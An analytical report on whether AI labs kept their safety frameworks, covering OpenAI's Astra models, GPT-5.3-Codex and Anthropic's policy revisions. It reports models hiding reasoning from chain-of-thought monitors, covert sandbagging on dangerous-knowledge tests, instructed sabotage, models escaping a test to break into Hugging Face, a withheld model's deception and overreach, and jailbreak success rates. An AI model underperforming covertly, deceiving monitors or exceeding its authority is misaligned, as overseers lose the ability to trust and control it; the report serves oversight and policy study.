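If tests can't settle whether a model is aligned, monitoring becomes more important. OpenAI began with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it watched. That is a lot of extra computing for a lab to accept, though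 METR later reported gaps in the system as it stood in July.

Astra's chain of thought is less useful to a monitor than Sol's. It is often shorter and leaves out incriminating details, and Astra has much more control over it. When OpenAI told models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length passages and Sol in 16.1%. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still answered a history question correctly.

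OpenAI also instructed both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

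This also affects the framework's other ratings. OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement partly because it solved 78% of a set of real research bugs, which was under the indicative threshold. That score is good evidence only if Astra was trying. The monitoring tests, in which OpenAI told Astra to cheat, don't show that it underperforms by its own choice, but they do show that OpenAI might not notice if it did.

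Monitors are better at catching conspicuous harm. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage copies of its internal systems, a specialised monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught almost all of it. The production system was weaker and sometimes rated the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team. After release, the monitor does not approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

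OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its alignment tests had improved, and OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection. But the model's awareness of tests weakens the alignment evidence, and its control over its reasoning makes monitoring less likely to catch a mistake in that evidence. OpenAI promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not state the limit.

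### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI's only instruction for a model with Critical cyber capability is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The detailed lists of safeguards at the end of the document cover only the High level.

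OpenAI did not make that update. Astra reached the threshold under the April 2025 version of the framework, and no revised version had appeared by early December 2026. The main body of the system card doesn't contain a Critical standard either. It describes what OpenAI did for Astra, including encryption, isolation, monitoring and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, but not what any Critical model would need or how well these measures must work.

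There is a case that OpenAI complied. The rule uses the word "specified", and OpenAI never promised to publish the standard, which it may have written internally. On 7 August it already had a set of stricter requirements, and it paused the Astra work that didn't meet them. On this reading, OpenAI applied the rule to each workload separately, pausing it until it met the requirements. The system card also refers to an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient, following the procedure in Appendix B. OpenAI had written only that it expected to make the missing update, which is weaker than a promise.

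A defender could add that a total halt would have been self-defeating. OpenAI had to run Astra to find out how dangerous it was, and had to train it further to make it refuse more attacks. A sensible rule would stop work that makes a model more capable but allow work that makes it safer.

The case for a breach is that OpenAI was still deciding on its requirements while development continued. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security rules. It held back the largest run until 28 August while it "established higher bars" for the training environment. If those bars were part of the Critical standard, the standard was unfinished for most of August, and OpenAI should have halted the smaller training runs too. Some of that training was for safety, but OpenAI did not say that all of it was.

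OpenAI did not need a confirmed Critical rating before acting, because its framework also calls for additional safeguards on models "forecasted to reach" Critical. It would therefore be awkward for OpenAI to defend itself by pointing out that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September. OpenAI had also treated earlier models as High when it could not rule out High capability, and it would be odd to take less care at the more dangerous level.

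The case for a breach seems stronger if we go by the framework's wording, because it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" and OpenAI paused only some workloads. OpenAI has a better case if we go by the framework's purpose, since it accepted delays and heavy costs to put protections in place before it scaled up training. The press mostly judged OpenAI by the purpose. Axios reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development as the framework required, although the framework requires a halt.

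If OpenAI did comply with its framework, then a lab can write the standard privately after building the model and decide for itself that the standard is good enough. The promise to halt may then delay the lab only for as long as it takes to write a document, which would defeat the purpose of setting conditions in advance. OpenAI has reason to keep some details from attackers, but it could have published the level of protection it was aiming for, such as the kinds of attacker its security must withstand.

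OpenAI seems to accept that the framework is out of date. When it promised in August to revise it, Axios reported that a rewrite was already under way and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency". More than three months later, the framework still had no published standard for the level that OpenAI's most dangerous models had reached.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

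OpenAI's next decision, however, was to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. At first sight, the framework seems to have played no part in the decision, because the model's deception and overreach fell outside the tracked categories.

The connection is closer for a model with Critical cyber capability. OpenAI has to show that such a model won't cause severe harm on its own, and its argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra relied heavily on the model's tendency to "stay within its authorized scope". GPT-6.1 did worse at this. If it was also at least as capable at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, as it probably was, OpenAI would have needed new evidence to reuse the earlier argument. It would also have had to show that its safeguards could withstand the deception.

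The framework gave OpenAI a good reason to stop GPT-6.1 but probably did not require it to. Saachi Jain cited poor results on alignment tests, not a finding that the safeguards failed the framework's standard. Leadership could have judged that stronger monitoring made up for weaker alignment and released the model within the written procedure. It had just made the opposite trade, accepting weaker monitoring because alignment had improved. Executive judgment therefore explains the decision better than the framework does, though the framework's tests and reports supplied some of the information behind it.

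OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after finding it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and withheld GPT-6.1 after finding it worse aligned than GPT-6 Astra. The two decisions suggest an unwritten rule that a new model must be at least as well aligned as the last one. Such a rule prevents backsliding and is easy to apply when nobody can measure alignment in absolute terms. But a model can be safer than the last one and still not be safe enough, especially when each model can do more damage than the one before. Mowshowitz made a similar point about Astra's resistance to jailbreaks.

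According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model for later versions while it worked on the failings. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. To be consistent, OpenAI would have needed evidence that the new model stayed within its authority and reported its work honestly at least as well as GPT-6 Astra had. The Preparedness Framework sets no pass mark for either behavior, so readers can't use it to check whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet.

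## How well have labs kept to their frameworks?

Before Astra, outsiders rarely caught a lab clearly breaking its own framework. More often they found that a lab had published its test results late or worded a rule so loosely that nobody could prove a breach. When a lab breaks a rule, a dangerous model may be in use without the promised protection. When it publishes late, the protection may be in place, but outsiders can't check it before the release. If a rule is too vague to break, perfect compliance with it is little evidence that a lab's models are safe.

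### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then five months old, required the company to test the model for dangerous capabilities and allowed its release only if it scored medium or below.

In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. A member of the Preparedness team said that the single week of testing was long enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

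On this evidence, OpenAI probably kept the rule. It ran the tests, and the system card it published nearly three months after the launch rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other categories. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that an analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. If that is right, OpenAI released the model based on results that it would have revised with more time.

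The beta framework set no minimum time for testing, so testing for only a week did not violate it. But test results are less informative when testers have only a few days, and a lab that has already sent out party invitations will find it harder to act on a bad result. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was again giving some testers only days with its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. Version 2 of the framework, published that month, also sets no minimum.

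### System cards that came late or not at all

In 2023 Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the first round of promises covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time. The commitments made in Seoul in 2024 also called for public transparency. In 2025 critics accused three labs of not meeting their commitments.

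Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (its name for a system card). It said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. A short card appeared on 16 April. Critics called it thin and were surprised that it didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. In August, sixty British MPs signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was honouring them.

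Google was about three weeks late. Calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse, because the public could already use it and the label doesn't make a dangerous ability less dangerous. However, the critics were relying mainly on Google's promises to governments, and the company's own framework set no clear deadline.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without publishing a system card. A spokesperson said the model didn't need one because it was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it said the model was no more intelligent than its o3 model and had done about as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests. It then published some of the test results.

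This defence is reasonable, because a weaker model probably adds little danger and the White House promise covered only models beyond the frontier. But OpenAI decides which of its models are at the frontier, and outsiders need the kind of information in a system card to check that decision. Version 2 of the framework, dated the day after the release, has the same weakness, because OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" without defining the term.

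Of the three labs, xAI has the weakest defence. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, presenting it as the best model in the world, but didn't publish a model card until 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public couldn't see the results. Stelling and colleagues cite the release as a failure to follow through, since xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI could answer that the framework was still a draft in July, but it had missed its own deadline for finishing it. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 scored above thresholds in the draft on cyber tests, and that xAI left those thresholds out of the final version in August.

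For readers who want to know whether a model is safe, its model card is most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to adopt the model and critics can still press for a delay. A lab that publishes the card six weeks later has only partly kept its promise, because the card still serves as a historical record but comes too late to inform those decisions.

### Claude Opus 4 and a rule that operated

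Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 is the best early example of a framework changing how a lab released a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In one trial, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the stronger protections without having established that the model crossed it. These protections included automated filters that checked conversations for dangerous weapons content in real time, limits on how much data could leave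 the systems holding the model's weights, and a requirement that two people approve certain kinds of access. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the lower level of protection.

Filters use computing power and sometimes block innocent users, and Anthropic had to build them before it knew for certain that it needed them. Anthropic also treated the two models differently, which is good evidence that the test results affected the decision.

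Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the requirement. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required Level 3 security to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, objected that this group could include many of the company's staff. Anthropic listed the change in the policy's public change log.

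Anthropic complied with the rule as it stood on 22 May, but it has not published an assessment against the 13 May wording, so it is unknown whether it could have met the older version. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, since protecting weights from a company's own engineers is very hard. But if Anthropic had left it in place and fallen short, it would have had to delay the model or admit a breach. Given the timing, the coming release very likely had something to do with the change.

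### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need safeguards against misalignment?

Before Astra, the closest case to a clear breach involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires for such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the claim and OpenAI's response that it was confident it had complied with the law, which obliges large labs to follow their own frameworks.

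OpenAI argued in its defence that a High cyber rating triggers these safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work at length without human direction. OpenAI had explained this in the model's system card, where it conceded that the existing wording was "ambiguous".

The disputed words come from one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. In one column, OpenAI describes two dangers of a High cyber model. Attackers could use it to automate and scale up their work, and "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", it could get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitors, weakening the company's control over every other risk. In the next column, OpenAI lists what it will do. One item, which doesn't mention autonomy, is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment".

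#### OpenAI's reading

OpenAI interprets the misalignment safeguards as a response to the second danger, which would make them depend on the same condition. This is a natural reading of a table that pairs each safeguard with a risk. It also fits OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards, in which staff start with the plausible ways a harm could happen. A model that loses track of its task after an hour has no plausible way to escape the company's systems and sabotage its research, so protecting against that would be wasted effort.

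But OpenAI did write other conditions into the safeguards column, limiting the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. If autonomy was also a condition, that column was the obvious place to state it.

OpenAI's reading also makes the item nearly redundant. Elsewhere, the framework says that a potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment report for any model that is High in a tracked category. That would already cover a cyber model with long-range autonomy. OpenAI could reply that this response was only "potential" and that the cyber row made it a firm requirement. That is possible, but it isn't the most natural reading of the text.

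#### The Midas Project's reading

The Midas Project reads the requirement literally, so a High cyber rating is enough for it to apply. Under this reading, OpenAI still wouldn't need new safeguards for a model that can't act alone, because the framework's appendix lets it meet the misalignment requirement with tests showing that the model lacks the autonomy to do the harm.

That makes the Midas Project's reading the better one, since it gives every part of the text a purpose and doesn't lead to absurd results. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The table seems ambiguous on its own, but much less so when read with the appendix.

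The Midas Project's reading would require OpenAI to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy before skipping the safeguards, while OpenAI's reading would let it skip them unless there was evidence that the model had that capability.

#### What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

OpenAI would have struggled to prove that the model lacked autonomy. In the system card, it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the world on measures of autonomous work.

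The other evidence was mixed. In the cyber tests, OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But Irregular reported that the model often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, which fits the model's failure on the long attacks in CyScenarioBench.

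On Apollo Research's sabotage tests, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human specialists. Apollo warned that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that rest on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI had made such an argument. But the tasks were short and Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, so the score is not evidence that the model could work alone for days.

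OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to two overlapping abilities. It treated the model as High partly because it could not rule out that the model could automate a cyber operation from beginning to end. But for long-range autonomy, it asked whether the model had demonstrated the ability. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, which overlaps heavily with automating a cyber operation, although a person might still steer an automated attack. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading.

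OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, and it believed the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitors reviewed activity after it happened, and OpenAI wrote that they did not prevent harm in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. OpenAI could have tried to meet the requirement by arguing that the model was well aligned, but it has not published such an argument or said that it wrote one.

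OpenAI therefore probably broke its rule. Nobody with the power to settle the question has done so, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The release caused no known harm. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release, which is hard to rebut. The framework has a procedure for amendments, but OpenAI instead announced its intended meaning in the system card for the model in dispute. It promised to state that meaning explicitly in a future version of the framework, but had not published one by early December 2026.

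#### The same safeguard in July

The argument resumed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) wrote in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* that the models had reportedly worked on their own for days. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that a model "clearly has long-range autonomy".

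OpenAI's February defence doesn't work for these models, because if they had long-range autonomy, the framework required misalignment safeguards on either reading. The company might argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework doesn't define. But OpenAI's own people were running the models, and its controls did not keep the models inside the test environment. If OpenAI had a misalignment Safeguards Report for them, the report overstated how well the controls worked.

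### Rules that are too vague to break

OpenAI's safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex attracted less attention than the misalignment dispute, but some of the test results were poor. OpenAI hired attackers to look for universal jailbreaks, which had to work on all six forbidden requests in a set. In 1,375 hours they submitted 21 attempts, of which six worked fully and 14 partly. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote a single-message universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded at least once on 78% of requests when testers could try each one up to 200 times.

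OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its hired attackers found should not block the release, and the SAG found the safeguards sufficient. They may have been right, because the hired attackers mainly tested one layer of the defences, on earlier models, and a real attacker who tried the same request 200 times would risk detection and a ban. But OpenAI's rule was that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it is hard to name a test result that would have broken that rule, since OpenAI could have made the same argument if the attackers had found twelve jailbreaks.

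Vague thresholds cause the same trouble. After the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin and Johnston told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. They had a good argument, since the models had found unknown flaws and used them against a real company without human guidance. But Johnston admitted that the wording left OpenAI room to disagree. A Critical model must be able to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that those used against Hugging Face were severe enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about it.

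The long-range autonomy condition has this defect too. When OpenAI moved autonomy out of its tracked categories in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that the ability was emerging fast. The objection looks stronger after the Codex dispute. OpenAI now says that an important safeguard depends on long-range autonomy, but it has set no threshold for that ability, so outsiders can't tell when the safeguard is due.

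Precise rules are easier to break than vague ones, but this is useful because it makes lapses easier to identify. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of scheduled tests three days late. The delay probably made no difference to anyone's safety, but Anthropic could notice, report and correct it only because its policy specified an interval. The same delay would not have broken a policy that called for tests "at appropriate times".

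### What the scorecards measure

Individual disputes are a poor guide to how labs generally behave, because outsiders hear mostly about releases that prompted a leak or a complaint. Three assessments cover more companies, but none directly measures whether labs follow their safety frameworks.

| Assessment | Sample | Scoring | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024 | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
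| Stelling and colleagues | 12 published safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100%, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power | Median 18%; Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16%, Cohere lowest at 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | 9 AI companies | 37 indicators in six areas, graded by seven outside experts | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, Meta D+, xAI F |

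OpenAI scored 83% in the first assessment and 33% in the second because the two measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point if it had published evidence that it did something it had promised, such as testing its models with outside attackers. Stelling and colleagues read only the framework and compared it with mature risk management. OpenAI published a great deal, but the commitments in its framework fell well short of what would be expected of an airline or a nuclear plant.

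The first study comes closest to measuring whether companies kept their promises, but it covers promises made to the White House rather than the companies' own frameworks. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so the complaints about GPT-4o's testing could not lower OpenAI's score. They did this for fairness, since every company could raise its score by publishing more. But a company may have scored zero because it didn't publish the relevant information. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security but chosen not to describe it, and others barely develop models of their own.

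Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. Their scores reflect what a company has written, so a company can score well while ignoring its promises, or poorly despite strong private practices. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set far too high. Several researchers checked the scores for consistency, but the scores still rest on judgment. They disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, a possible conflict of interest. G42's framework came third with 24%.

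Their most useful finding is that the commitments were often too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them. Labs could write much firmer rules by borrowing from each other, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So the vagueness isn't simply because the subject is new.

The Future of Life Institute assesses AI companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its reviewers considered published material, press investigations and the companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks alone, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. They criticised xAI for having no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

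These grades are best read as informed opinion. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, some reviewers did not grade every area, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Only five of the nine companies returned the survey, and xAI was not among them. Because of the cut-off date, the grades do not cover the Hugging Face break-in or Astra.

In the index's most worrying finding, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. A compliance audit would miss these changes because it checks labs only against their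 current commitments.

To check whether a lab followed its framework, an auditor would have to compare what the framework required on the day of a release with what the lab had done by then. For OpenAI, the auditor would need the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the date of each. OpenAI doesn't publish these in full.

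## How have labs rewritten their frameworks?

An auditor checking a release would first need to know which version of the framework applied that day. OpenAI has rewritten its Preparedness Framework once, in April 2025. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023, and in the fifth it dropped its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind. A lab can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first, so a clean record means little unless we also know how the rules have changed.

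### OpenAI's beta and version 2

In version 2, OpenAI asked its staff for better evidence about each release, but it tracked fewer dangers and dropped several routine duties.

| Subject | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical | Disputed |
| Release | Only if the model scores medium or below with its safeguards on | A High model can go out if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Disputed |
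| Development | Only if the model scores high or below with its safeguards on; safety work can continue | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter on paper |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research Category | Looser |
| Acting and self-copying without human direction | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Research Categories; only AI self-improvement is tracked | Looser |
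| Timing of tests | Whenever effective computing power doubles, among other times | Before each release the framework covers | Looser |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | No requirement | Looser |
| Evidence | A scorecard | A Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Tighter |

Both the beta and the later version of OpenAI's framework allowed the release of a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough, so the later version did not lift a ban. Under the beta, OpenAI scored each model without safeguards and again with them, and used only the second score to decide whether it could release the model. OpenAI noted in the beta that limiting access to trusted users might be enough.

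The two versions differ in what the protections have to achieve. In the beta, a model rated medium in biology was one that helped existing experts but gave no meaningful help to people with only basic training. This gave staff a defined level to aim for, although the beta's method of measuring it was poor. Version 2 has a better method but a vaguer target. OpenAI explained that the two lower levels had played no part in its day-to-day preparedness work, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that made medium the highest level allowed for release.

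OpenAI's rule on developing critical models got stricter, at least in its wording. The beta allowed work that made these models safer, but OpenAI dropped that exception from version 2, which simply requires it to halt development. OpenAI could have used the exception in August 2026, when it kept training Astra on a smaller scale and defended some of that work as safety research.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework drew more public criticism than any other change. Persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI had rated GPT-4o above low. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. OpenAI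 has a fair argument that persuasion doesn't fit the framework, since its effects are hard to measure and usually build up slowly enough for someone to respond. But usage rules apply to customers after the launch, and no persuasion test result, however bad, can now hold up a release under the framework.

The reason OpenAI gave for moving nuclear weapons, that so much of the subject is classified, is stronger than its reason for moving autonomy, which looks weaker after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

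Some smaller edits also matter. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, complained that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests on fine-tuned models (ones given extra training on a dangerous task) unless it planned to release the weights, and that it had not listed this change. In the beta, OpenAI promised that independent auditors would check its test results. In version 2, it promised instead to work with outside testers when feasible and when it thinks a release warrants it. It also added the marginal-risk clause, which lets it adjust safeguards after a rival's careless release.

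Version 2 lowered the threshold for High in cybersecurity and raised the threshold for Critical in biology. In the beta, a model was High in cybersecurity if it could develop exploits against hardened targets, or carry out a whole operation, without human help. In version 2, it only has to remove a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale, so GPT-5.3-Codex might well have stayed at Medium under the old wording. In biology, a model was Critical under the beta if it let anyone, trained or not, make a known weapon. Under version 2 that model would be High, and OpenAI would need safeguards before release but not during development.

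OpenAI's decision to stop requiring drills looked minor in 2025. The drills were meant to let staff practise responding to a fast-moving emergency, including resisting commercial pressure. OpenAI may still hold them voluntarily. But in June 2026 its responders advised against stopping the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, the kind of decision staff would practise making in a drill.

OpenAI did, however, add Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, in which staff must put their reasoning in writing. Anthropic had introduced reports with nearly the same names six months earlier, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is probably better for readers who care mainly about the quality of a single release decision, but it is worse for those who want to know in advance what OpenAI will test and when.

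### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the company's first RSP as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The first RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop until they were.

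Anthropic kept this promise in version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024. It described the new version as "more flexible and nuanced" in its announcement, which is reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Much of the flexibility came from removing numbers. Anthropic dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer between its current models and a capability threshold, because the science of testing couldn't support so precise a figure. It also extended the maximum gap between full rounds of tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the deadline in the same month it admitted missing it by three days.

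Version 2.0 also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, and instead required only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the old trigger as a stopgap and no longer thought the ability, at that level, needed ASL-3 protection. In exchange, version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, which has since become the most important threshold in the policy.

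In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic split that research threshold in two and added another for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. Anthropic argued that the promise added unnecessary complexity because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. That may be true, but the promise was the part of the policy that would have forced the company to decide what ASL-4 meant. Eleven months later, when Anthropic explained why it was abandoning the old structure, the higher levels were still "largely undefined".

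Version 2.2 followed six weeks later, with the narrower security standard that preceded Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the standard could leave out insiders because the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. A universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft, it said, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. This account of the threat is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had not offered it the week before a launch.

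### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published on 24 February, introduced a split between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote there that "we cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally". It kept the ASL-3 protections for existing models as firm commitments but dropped the promise to stop training or releasing stronger models until stronger safeguards were ready.

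In its place, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, many with dates. One goal is to keep central records of all its important AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble from employees or models. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress. It also promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. Anthropic met its jailbreak-finding goal in October, which shows that the method can produce a checkable result. But Anthropic faces only some embarrassment if it misses a goal, whereas missing a safeguard under the old policy would have stopped its next model.

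Anthropic's other new duty is to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. They must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has promised to be this candid.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers "highly capable" models, meaning roughly ones that could dramatically speed up AI research, and if Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic said in February that none of its models required this yet. The reviewers can't have a financial stake in the company, and they publish their criticisms. They receive the report around the time it goes to the board, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and have 30 days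 to comment. Their review will therefore usually come too late to change a decision, though it can embarrass Anthropic.

Anthropic does still promise to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

- If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
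- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months away from a model that could automate AI research, and that one rival has strong protections while the other has weak ones. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first promise doesn't apply. The second doesn't apply either, because one rival's protections are weak. Only the promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards still applies, and Anthropic specifies that this need not involve a delay. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but it hasn't promised to. This case is also the most likely one, since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's own estimate.

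### Did Anthropic break its promise?

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are already available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but these uncertain findings didn't persuade them.

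Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. The third was that one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

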